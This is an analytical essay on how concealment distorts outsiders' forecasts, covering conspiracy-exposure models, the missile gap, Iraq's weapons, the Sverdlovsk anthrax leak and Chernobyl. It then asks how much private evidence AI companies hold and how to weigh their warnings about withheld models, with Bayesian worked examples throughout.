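Grimes used the lowest value, which favours the conspirators. With that value, a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. For the chance of exposure to stay below 5% over five years, a conspiracy could have at most about 2,500 members.

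Grimes's paper originally miscalculated the chance of exposure for secrets whose keepers die off, because it multiplied the current rate of exposure by the whole time elapsed. Suppose the rate is 0.10 a year for ten years, giving a 63% chance of exposure, and then falls to 0.04 by year fifteen as people die. The original formula gives only a 45% chance of exposure by year fifteen. That is impossible, because a secret exposed by year ten is still exposed five years later. Grimes's correction, published the same year, adds up the risk over time as the number of people changes.

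The correction does not address how the cases were chosen. All three secrets in the table had been exposed, so the data include none that stayed secret. Ablon and Bogart avoided this mistake in their study of a stockpile of software flaws by also counting those that were still secret. In an invented example, ten organisations each keep a secret. Three of the secrets come out after 6 years, and seven are still secret after 50. A researcher who sees only the three exposed secrets finds 3 exposures in 18 years of secrecy, or 17% a year. The full record has 3 exposures in 368 years of secrecy, or 0.8% a year, about a twentieth of that rate. Nobody has a complete list of secrets that are still safe, but a researcher could reduce the bias by including those that came out only when a government opened its archives on schedule.

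The numbers of people in the table introduce an error in the other direction. The NSA's 30,000 was roughly its whole staff, most of whom would not have known about the surveillance programme. Because fewer people knew the secret, each must have been more likely to expose it than the table implies.

The range of *p* matters more to a forecaster than the formula. Suppose 1,000 employees of an AI company know that an *internally deployed model*, which the company uses for its own work, has a dangerous ability. The chance of exposure reaches 50% after about 170 years with the lowest value of *p*, and after about 3 years with the FBI value. AI staff may talk more readily than either value implies, since more than two dozen people had described unreleased models to Axios by 2026. However, describing a product to a journalist is less risky than exposing a crime.

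The model also assumes that a secret ends once someone reveals it. But a Copenhagen newspaper reported the Kyshtym accident within seven months, in a garbled form that linked it to weapons tests, and specialists were still arguing 25 years later about whether it had happened.

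## Where concealment produces systematic errors

The specialists who doubted the Kyshtym explosion underestimated what the Soviet Union was hiding. In the same years, American intelligence agencies thought it had far more missiles than it did. The truth about both came out later, as it did about Iraq's weapons, a Soviet anthrax outbreak and the design of the Chernobyl reactor. These cases show where outsiders' reasoning failed, and they include large errors in both directions. They cannot show how often outsiders go wrong, because historians write more about bad estimates than good ones.

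### Soviet missiles, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a type that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American politicians and officers began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the controversy, reprints an internal history that compares the agencies' forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

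The agencies pooled their judgements in National Intelligence Estimates, which also recorded dissents. The table shows how many ICBMs they expected the Soviet Union to have ready on launchers in mid-1961, when the actual number was four. The last row gives their September 1961 estimate of its strength at that time.

| Date of estimate | Army and Navy | CIA or majority view | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
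| February 1960 | Low end of the majority range | 140–200 | 185 |
| Later in 1960 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 |

The middle row comes from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last row comes from the September estimate, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The majority estimate of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high.

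The analysts' main evidence was flight tests, Soviet statements, and calculations of what Soviet factories could produce. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Two senior CIA analysts who assessed such statements that June accepted that mass production had begun. The low end of the February 1960 range was based on the assumption that one factory was making missiles, and the high end on the assumption that two were.

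Nobody had found an operational launch site. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam and listed four others as possible, including Plesetsk, where the Soviet Union was building launchers for its first ICBM, the SS-6.

The analysts' main mistake was to infer from continued testing that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 in large numbers. The September 1961 estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had found the missile too cumbersome and decided in about 1958 to build only a few while they waited for a smaller successor. Testing had already shown signs of restraint. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts expected 20 to 30 further tests by the following July, but there had been only 15 when it met again in August 1959. The panel concluded that the programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, yet still thought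 the Soviet Union could have as many as 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

The failure to find launch sites was also evidence that there were few of them, but its strength depended on how much of the country the Americans had photographed. According to the September 1961 estimate, new complexes had about eight launchers each and took more than 18 months to complete. To have 140 launchers by mid-1961, the Soviet Union would have needed about 18 complexes under construction in April 1960. Suppose American spy planes had photographed a random fifth of the places where a complex could be (an invented figure). The chance of missing all 18 would be 0.8^18, or about 2%. If they had photographed only a twentieth, the chance would be about 40%, and the lack of sightings would be weak evidence.

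Analysts in 1960 did not know how large a complex was, but they could have made a similar calculation from other traces. One of them, Roland Inlow, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers. Gaps in the photographs could explain why nobody had seen a launch site, but not why there was so little sign anywhere of construction on that scale.

The Air Force thought the agencies were missing the evidence. Bird and Bird point out that it also stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat, which would justify a larger Air Force budget. Self-interest may explain why the Air Force's figures were higher than those of the Army and Navy, but not why the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, also estimated more than ten times the true number.

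Better evidence ended the dispute. The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The agencies then cut their estimate of current strength and predicted that there would be 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963. The actual number was 91.

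The new evidence hardly changed the estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. Analysts had been roughly right about these missiles but far off about the long-range ones, although the Soviet Union had tried to keep both programmes secret.

### Iraq, 2002

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq declared part of its arsenal, hid the rest, and then secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, keeping few records. It kept lying about its past programmes until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run them, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents.

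In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, American investigators found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles, and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The presidential WMD Commission that reviewed the failure concluded that the analysts had told the president what they believed and "were simply wrong". It found no indication that the intelligence agencies had distorted the evidence.

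In a 2006 review of its own reasoning, the CIA acknowledged that its analysts had spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed, because Iraq had deceived inspectors for so long and its outward behaviour had changed little. By the end of 1995, most of what Iraq said was accurate. The National Security Archive later published the review, and PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) quotes the acknowledgement.

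The unraveling argument would have misled an outsider here. A government that faces invasion has a strong reason to prove that it has no weapons, so its failure to do so seems to show that it has them. But Iraq could not fully prove that it had none, because it had destroyed weapons without witnesses or proper records. Inspectors could not account for some of the material Iraq had once made or bought, and they could not tell whether Iraq had hidden it or destroyed it. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, also told the FBI after his capture that he had worried about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran. Two of the conditions for unraveling therefore failed, because Iraq could not prove the good news and did not clearly gain from proving it to everyone.

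Analysts also misread evidence that Iraq was trying to comply. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Powell presented this as an attempt to hide weapons from inspectors. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later US military study found that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misunderstood the order. Iraqi officers were clearing away remnants of old programmes so that inspectors would find nothing suspicious.

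Invented numbers illustrate how much this mattered. Suppose an analyst initially puts the probability that Iraq has hidden weapons at 50%, and thinks the chance of intercepting such an order is 50% if it has them and 5% if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so intercepting the order raises the probability of weapons to 91%. But a government with no weapons might give the same order while tidying up for an inspection. If that possibility raises the chance of intercepting the order when there are no weapons to 40%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25 and the probability of weapons rises only to 56%. The analyst has to imagine how an innocent but frightened government would behave, and the CIA's analysts seem to have given this too little thought.

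### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, 1979

Outsiders put too much weight on the Iraqi government's past deception, but some of them trusted the Soviet government's explanations too much. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing germ weapons. In April and May 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US agencies said that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, which would mean that the Soviet Union was probably breaking the treaty.

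The meat explanation seemed reasonable because anthrax occurs naturally in the region, people can catch it from infected meat, and livestock near the city had died. In 1988 Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak presented this account in the United States. Several American scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and prominent opponent of biological weapons. But they were judging evidence that the Soviet government had selected, and no independent scientist had yet been able to investigate in Sverdlovsk.

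Meselson led a team that finally did so in 1992. By then most of the hospital records had disappeared or were in the hands of the KGB, the Soviet security service. *Anthrax*, a book by the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, describes how she found victims' families and collected their accounts instead. The team also spoke to doctors, visited cemeteries and examined tissue from autopsies.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. The zone ran parallel to the northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. The paper concluded that an airborne release from the laboratory had caused the deaths.

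The map was decisive because the two explanations predicted different patterns. If a tenth of the city's population lived or worked in the zone and contaminated meat had reached all districts equally, the chance that at least eight of ten randomly chosen victims came from the zone would be less than one in two million. A single butcher's shop could also produce a cluster, but there would be no reason for it to line up with both the laboratory and the wind. The livestock deaths alone barely helped to distinguish the explanations, since both accounted for them. The scientists who accepted the meat story had checked it against the facts they were given, but they had no access to the facts that could have refuted it.

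Rumours led to the opposite error about the number of victims. Some early reports put deaths at 30 to 40 a day. Infection Control Today's *TGen-NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome* puts the total at nearly 70. That total depended partly on luck. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian part of the Soviet programme, told the American television series Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. He thought that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city. This is a single estimate from someone who was not an independent witness, but a forecaster who judged the danger from the death toll alone would have missed this possibility.

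The Sverdlovsk outbreak came from a secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union expanded for decades while officially banning it. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. They could not have learned this even from a correct account of the outbreak, because an escape from one laboratory shows that it had spores, but not how many other laboratories there were.

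Russian President Boris Yeltsin later acknowledged the accident, but The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak* notes that some Russian officials still blame contaminated meat for the outbreak.

### The control rods at Chernobyl

The outsiders discussed so far have been foreign analysts and scientists, but at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, the reactor's own operators lacked the crucial evidence.

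The reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design with 211 control rods. Most had an upper section that slowed the reaction by absorbing neutrons and a lower section of graphite. When operators pulled such a rod all the way out, its graphite section stayed in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. When they lowered the rod again, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up until the absorbing section arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. If nearly all the rods were out, an emergency shutdown could therefore begin by raising the reactor's power.

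IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency that includes the findings of a 1991 Soviet commission, reports that engineers measured this effect in late 1983, during the start-up of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The scientific institute responsible for the RBMK warned that an emergency shutdown might increase the reaction, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

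In 1984 the chief design organisation told all RBMK stations that it planned to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150. But it never imposed the limit, and nobody explained to the operators why it mattered. Many specialists apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Information about the design flaw was lost without anyone needing to suppress it, as in Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster.

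An accident at the Leningrad power station in 1975 had already revealed related weaknesses. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, one of the tubes that hold the reactor's fuel. The next year, a government commission called for work on the emergency shutdown system, so it evidently suspected the design. The staff at Chernobyl did not learn what had really happened at Leningrad.

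According to an operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International, new regulations after the Leningrad accident required operators to shut the reactor down if the *reactivity margin* fell below 15 rods. The margin is roughly the absorbing power still in the core, measured in control rods. Operators thought the rule was there to help them keep power evenly distributed. The documents did not mention that, with a low margin, the emergency system could increase the reactor's power instead of shutting it down. The margin was also hard to monitor, because the computer that calculated it was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

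On the night of the accident, operators were running an electrical test with a margin well below the limit. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor's power surged. The IAEA's advisers say nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but that the rods were probably a decisive factor.

In August 1986 Soviet experts presented their explanation at a meeting in Vienna. They admitted one design problem, which was that more steam in the core sped up the reaction. The Los Angeles Times reported this at the time in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. But the experts left out the flaw in the rods and blamed an extremely unlikely combination of rule violations by the operators. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible. In 1992 they revised their view after learning that some of the supposed violations, such as running the reactor at low power,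 had not been against the rules. They still thought the operators had shown poor judgement and that changing the test on the spot was a serious mistake.

The official explanation made another accident seem much less likely than it was. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster requires six independent violations, each with a 1 in 10 chance of happening during a test. The chance of all six is one in a million. But the Soviet commission described how a reactor could get into a similar state with no violations. If an automatic system cut the power of a reactor that had a margin of 26 rods, the margin could fall below 15 within about an hour. Shutting the reactor down at that point could have caused the same kind of accident. A forecaster should therefore have asked how often reactors got into this state, whether or not their operators broke the rules.

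Outsiders had two clues to the missing information. The first came when some Western scientists put the Soviet data into their own models and could not reproduce the power surge. They looked for another cause and proposed the rods, and Soviet experts confirmed the effect in 1987. The second clue was the repairs. Less than six weeks after the accident, Soviet engineers had drawn up plans to keep most rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core and to raise the minimum margin from 15 to 30. They would have had little reason to change the position of the rods if they had believed that the operators were entirely to blame. A holder's repairs can therefore show what it thinks went wrong, even when its public explanation does not.

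### Errors that recur

Similar mistakes appear in cases that otherwise have little in common. An outsider could have detected most of these mistakes with observations available at the time, though not always easily.

#### Assuming that others reason as we do

American missile analysts used what they knew about their own country's programme to work out what a large Soviet one would look like, which helped them identify what was missing. But they also assumed that a country with a working missile would want to deploy many of them, and the Soviet leaders preferred to wait for a better one. A similar assumption could lead analysts to underestimate the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, so it was easy to suppose that the Soviet Union also had little use for them.

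According to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, Saddam Hussein misjudged American intentions partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If he believed the CIA already knew he had no weapons of mass destruction, he would have seen less need to prove it. In its review, the CIA criticised its analysts for failing to see events as "a paranoid dictatorship" would.

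An outsider can test such an assumption by asking what else the holder would do if it were true. When the United States ended its biological weapons programme, it turned much of its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, over to civilian research. If the Soviet Union had made the same decision, outsiders might have expected a similar conversion, but its military laboratory in Sverdlovsk stayed closed to them.

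#### Building a base rate from visible cases

Published accounts of anthrax outbreaks are likely to underrepresent laboratory escapes, because farmers and local doctors have little reason to hide a natural outbreak but a government has strong reasons to hide an escape from a secret weapons laboratory. Most of the outbreaks that doctors had read about came from animals, so contaminated meat seemed the likely cause at Sverdlovsk.

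As with undercounted accidents, the estimate depends heavily on the reporting probability. Suppose that outsiders know of 40 outbreaks from animals and none from weapons laboratories, and that they learn of 80% of animal outbreaks but only 5% of laboratory ones. The true number of animal outbreaks is then about 50. By the rule of three, there could have been up to 3/0.05, or 60, laboratory outbreaks. Outsiders therefore cannot conclude from the record that laboratory outbreaks are rarer.

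An outsider can detect errors caused by concealment if they sort the known cases according to who had a reason to hide them. If causes that would embarrass the people holding the information are almost absent, the record probably reflects what those people were willing to report. The operators at Chernobyl had the same problem, since they knew of the Leningrad accident only as a manufacturing defect and could not treat it as a warning about the design.

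#### Treating secrecy as a sign of guilt

The Soviet Union kept foreigners away from its missile sites to hide weakness and from its biological laboratories to hide a large illegal programme. It was almost equally likely to be secretive whether it was hiding weakness or such a programme, so secrecy alone should not have changed forecasts much.

As with the gap in the physics journals, an outsider can check whether the holder of the information is more secretive about this subject than about related, harmless ones. For Iraq, an outsider would have compared it with the secrecy around presidential palaces and security offices, which the government had reasons to close to inspectors even if they contained no weapons.

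#### Missing a change in the disclosure rule

Analysts learned in the early 1990s that Iraq lied about its weapons, and they kept assuming it was lying after it had become mostly truthful. According to Time's article on the CIA's review, the agency believed Saddam was still lying about having such weapons because he had lied about them before.

Analysts can avoid relying on outdated evidence of a holder's honesty by keeping a dated record of its checkable statements. In a hypothetical example, inspectors confirm 8 of 20 statements in one period and 18 of 20 in the next. An analyst who combines the periods will think the holder tells the truth 65% of the time, when the recent figure is 90%. UN inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002 visited about 400 sites in under four months and found no weapons stockpiles. This should have made analysts doubt a forecast that rested so heavily on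 Iraq's behaviour before 1995, although it did not prove that Iraq had no stockpiles.

Outsiders can also wrongly conclude that a government has become more open about a particular risk. By 1988 the Soviet government had become more open about many subjects, including parts of the Chernobyl story, and this may have made its physicians' account of Sverdlovsk more convincing. But its policy of secrecy about biological weapons had not changed. A forecaster should therefore keep a separate record of a government's truthfulness on each subject.

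#### Dividing the evidence

At Chernobyl, the designers knew that the control rods could speed up the reaction when the reactivity margin was low. The operators probably knew that the margin was falling, but not how low it had become. Nobody who could have stopped the test had both pieces of information. American intelligence agencies had a milder version of this problem in early 1960, when the Air Force had not shared the evidence for its extensive list of suspected missile sites. The committee on missile intelligence had to request the evidence in writing before other analysts could examine it. They then judged most of the sites doubtful or worse.

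An outsider can notice that an organisation has shared a secret with only some of its people, even without knowing the secret. An inspector could have asked both the operators at Chernobyl and the reactor's designers why the reactivity margin had to stay above 15 rods. The operators would have said that it kept the power evenly distributed. The designers, if they had answered candidly, would have added that it affected whether the reactor could shut down safely.

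## What access to secret evidence is worth, and how far to trust those who have it

The designers of the Chernobyl reactor knew one fact that would have greatly helped its operators. Secret evidence is not always so useful, because some of it repeats what outsiders can find out for themselves and some of it is wrong. Before deferring to an intelligence analyst or an engineer at an AI company, an outsider needs a rough idea of how much better informed that person is, which a few comparisons can provide.

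### Volunteers and analysts with classified information

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how five teams gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year it identified the most accurate 2% and called them superforecasters.

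The intelligence agencies had their own prediction market, where analysts with access to classified information bought and sold shares that paid out if an event happened. The share price served as the group's probability. Between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, 139 questions ran both in this market and in the Good Judgment Project, and Seth Goldstein of IARPA and his colleagues compared the results. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project.

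The percentage refers to Brier scores, which measure the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. In the tournament's version, someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The analysts' market scored 0.23 and the project's best method scored 0.15. If Goldstein used the same version, the market did about as well as a person who is 87% sure of every answer and right 87% of the time, and for the best method both figures would be about 92%.

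A stronger and better-known claim comes from the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, who wrote in November 2013 that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepts. Goldstein's comparison does not support this claim. It could have been at most part of his source, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then. The project's figure also combined superforecasters' forecasts with those of ordinary volunteers, so the comparison does not show how superforecasters did on their own.

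The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The project's best method took the latest forecasts from selected volunteers and gave more weight to those with a good record, relevant expertise and a promising psychological profile. It then pushed the weighted average towards 0% or 100%, which makes sense when people have different evidence. If two people start at 50% and each reaches 70% from separate evidence, someone with both pieces of evidence should be at 84%, so the average of 70% is too cautious.

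technicalities and Misha_Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb, set the project's other results beside the best one:

| How the project combined its volunteers' forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Weighted average, pushed towards 0% or 100% | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About equal |
| Simple average | Notably worse |

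Goldstein's team chose the best method after seeing the results, which flatters it, although they reported that several others came within 2%.

The middle row is the fairest test of what the secrets were worth, because both groups used a market. The groups tied, but classified information may still have given the analysts an advantage that two handicaps cancelled. Analysts could choose their questions, and a commenter on the Arb review points out that some may have forecast outside their expertise, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa guessing the price of the rouble. Secrecy also limits the number of people who can trade, and markets with few traders tend to be less accurate. If the analysts did have an advantage, it was small enough for differences in method to hide it.

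Another study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), compared the analysts' market with the agencies' written reports. The reports seldom gave numbers, so five analysts who had not worked on them read them and translated phrases such as "it is likely that" into probabilities. The market was more accurate. Mandel (2019) disputed the conclusion in *Too soon to tell*. The Arb review cites his finding that the accuracy of the readers' translations had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of their own forecasts. Five readers provide only weak evidence, but the study may have measured their forecasting ability more than the accuracy of the reports. Stastny and Lehner also found that reading the reports did not, on average, make the readers' own forecasts more accurate.

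We can learn little about catastrophic risks from this. IARPA picked questions that would soon have public answers and for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. Knowing about a hidden germ weapons laboratory would not have improved an analyst's score unless the laboratory affected one of those answers.

### ExxonMobil's climate projections

A company's private evidence can be good but no better than public evidence. In 2015 journalists found memos showing that the oil company Exxon (now ExxonMobil) had recognised since the late 1970s that its products could warm the planet. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked how accurate the company's scientists had been. They reviewed more than 100 internal and published reports and, according to CNN's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, found 12 documents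 with projections they could compare with later temperatures.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* reports that between 63% and 83% of the company's projections were accurate. On average, they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, plus or minus 0.04. Academic and government scientists predicted the same amount, within the margin of uncertainty. An outsider who had read all the company's files in 1985 would therefore have forecast about as much warming as someone who had read only the public science.

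Exxon's files would have been more useful as evidence about the company than about the climate. According to PIK's press release *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), the company publicly exaggerated the uncertainties and criticised climate models, while its own scientists agreed with scientists elsewhere. An outsider might reasonably have supposed that a firm with so many scientists had private reasons for its doubts.

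In an invented example, an outsider who has read the public science is 90% sure that burning oil will cause serious warming, and then an oil company says it doubts this. If he treats the company's doubt as an independent expert's opinion, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, his confidence drops to 75%. But the company has a motive to express doubt whatever its scientists find. If it would do so with probability 0.90 when the warming is real and 0.95 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is about 0.95 and his confidence should stay at about 90%.

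ExxonMobil's secret climate research added little to public forecasts because universities and governments could study the same atmosphere. Access to secret evidence is worth more when only the holder can run the experiments that produce it. An AI company is usually the only one that can run experiments on a model it has trained but not released.

### How far ahead AI company staff can see

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and does not work for an AI developer. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), he guessed that a job at a leading AI company, with the private information that comes with it, would be as useful to him for making AI safer as a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now. The AI company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

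In his view, the most valuable private information concerns safety work: how companies train models to behave well, what problems arise, and how the companies respond. Little of this is public. Early knowledge of what new models can do comes second. He argues that secret algorithms matter least, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best private ones, and most of what researchers know about the risks does not depend on such details.

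His examples of hidden progress vary widely:

| What insiders knew | How long before outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had finished the main stage of training GPT-4 | About 7 months, until the model's release |
| OpenAI had the work behind o1, its first "reasoning" model | 10 months, from November 2023 to September 2024 |
| Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally | 1 month, until it published test results |

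The lags in these cases average six months, but Shlegeris remembered the cases because they mattered, so the average would overstate the usual lag. But he also talks to company staff constantly and hears rumours that most forecasters don't. For those forecasters, a job inside a company would probably be worth more than 2.5 months.

Employees also know less than outsiders may think. They see their own company's secrets but must guess at its rivals'. Companies restrict information internally too, and Shlegeris thinks a technical employee's knowledge is somewhat more than halfway from his own to the chief executive's. The success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who built it.

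Revenue forecasts offer a small check on how much inside information helps. At the end of 2024 an online survey asked people to forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI a year later. Epoch AI's review of the results put the median forecast at $16 billion and the outcome at $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old for OpenAI, while the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the true starting figure. Knowing that figure, as the companies' accountants did, would therefore have removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year, which the accountants may not have expected either.

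Shlegeris expected the insiders' advantage to shrink for a while, because competition forces companies to release models quickly. He thought it might later grow a great deal. A company whose models speed up its own research could pull ahead of its rivals and face less pressure to release anything. Gossip might stop reaching outsiders, and companies might sell finished products that reveal little about the underlying models.

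A lag of 2.5 months would also matter more if progress sped up. If some measure of ability doubles every eight months, an outsider who is 2.5 months behind underestimates it by a factor of 1.2. If it doubles every two months, the factor is 2.4.

The rest of 2026 did not fit the prediction of a shrinking gap. On 8 September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra, its newest release, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than any they sold, and that people there were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. Shlegeris had expected companies to hold models back because they were comfortably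 ahead, whereas Mills' sources gave safety as the reason. In both cases, outsiders can no longer observe the models.

Giving the delay as a single number of months also obscures the difference between when outsiders hear about a model and when they can test it. Outsiders learned Mythos Preview's test results after a month, but most could not run the model to check them. If a company never releases a model, most outsiders can never run it to check its test results.

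### Updating on a warning without its evidence

Those who withhold evidence may still announce their conclusions. For example, a company can say that its new system is too dangerous to release without publishing any of the tests that led it to think so. Outsiders can treat the announcement itself as evidence.

Suppose the prior probability of a severe risk is 10%. An organization with secret evidence warns with probability 0.6 if the risk is severe. It warns with probability 0.3 if the risk is not severe, because it sometimes makes mistakes, covers itself against blame or wants attention. A warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or 18%. Then an independent laboratory tests the system and gets a result eight times as likely if the risk is severe as if it is not. The odds become 16:9, or 64%.

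Other holders would deserve more or less attention. With the same prior and invented figures:

| Holder | Chance of a warning if the risk is severe | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about almost every product | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Warns fairly often | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 18% |
| Warns only when it also gives up a large sale | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |

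A warning is more convincing when the holder of secret evidence has to sacrifice something to issue it, because a holder with a safe product would seldom do so. Outsiders should check that the sacrifice is real, since a company that could not have supplied its product to everyone anyway gives up little by restricting it.

Silence from the holder in the original example would lower the probability from 10% to 6%.

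The laboratory's result counts in full only if it does not depend on the holder's. If the laboratory borrows the holder's test, it will repeat any mistake in that test, and the second likelihood ratio should be well below 8. A newspaper that only repeats the warning adds no evidence. A reader who counted the warning and the article separately, each with a ratio of 2, would reach 31% when the estimate should have stayed at 18%.

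### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but withheld the full version, warning that people could use it to mass-produce propaganda or misleading text. The Blaze recalled this warning in 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Much stronger models can now do what the company feared, but its warning about GPT-2 itself looks like a false alarm, or at least a burdensome precaution.

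One false alarm should not greatly change how much a forecaster trusts later warnings. Suppose the 0.3 in the example came from ten past cases in which the risk was not severe, and holders warned in three of them. Adding GPT-2 makes it 4 of 11, or 0.36. The likelihood ratio then falls from 2 to 1.65, and a new warning raises the 10% prior to 15% instead of 18%.

Anthropic's April 2026 warning was about hacking. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software and in shared open-source code. Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities within 6 to 18 months.

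This warning is more informative than a press release alone for two reasons. First, Anthropic had already been telling senior US officials privately that the model made large attacks much more likely in 2026, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain: AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported in March. A private warning to the government is a poor way to advertise, although this one reached the press before the launch. Second, Anthropic let dozens of organisations with skilled security teams use the model. If the model had found few flaws, many people outside the company would have known, so bluffing would have been risky. But these organisations had some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, so their silence would not have proved much.

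Such warnings are weaker evidence of severe risk if some are marketing, as sceptics suspect because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very capable, but they are still evidence. Suppose that the holder in the example now warns for publicity in half the cases where it would have kept quiet. The chance of a warning rises from 0.6 to 0.8 if the risk is severe and from 0.3 to 0.65 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2 and the posterior 12%. A warning would be evidence of safety only if companies with harmless products were more likely to issue one than companies with dangerous ones.

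Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI builders sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he had heard senior people express fears in private that they toned down for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said Coxon was right. These statements are good evidence that people at the company mean what they say, but weaker evidence that they are correct. American intelligence analysts sincerely believed in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and they were wrong.

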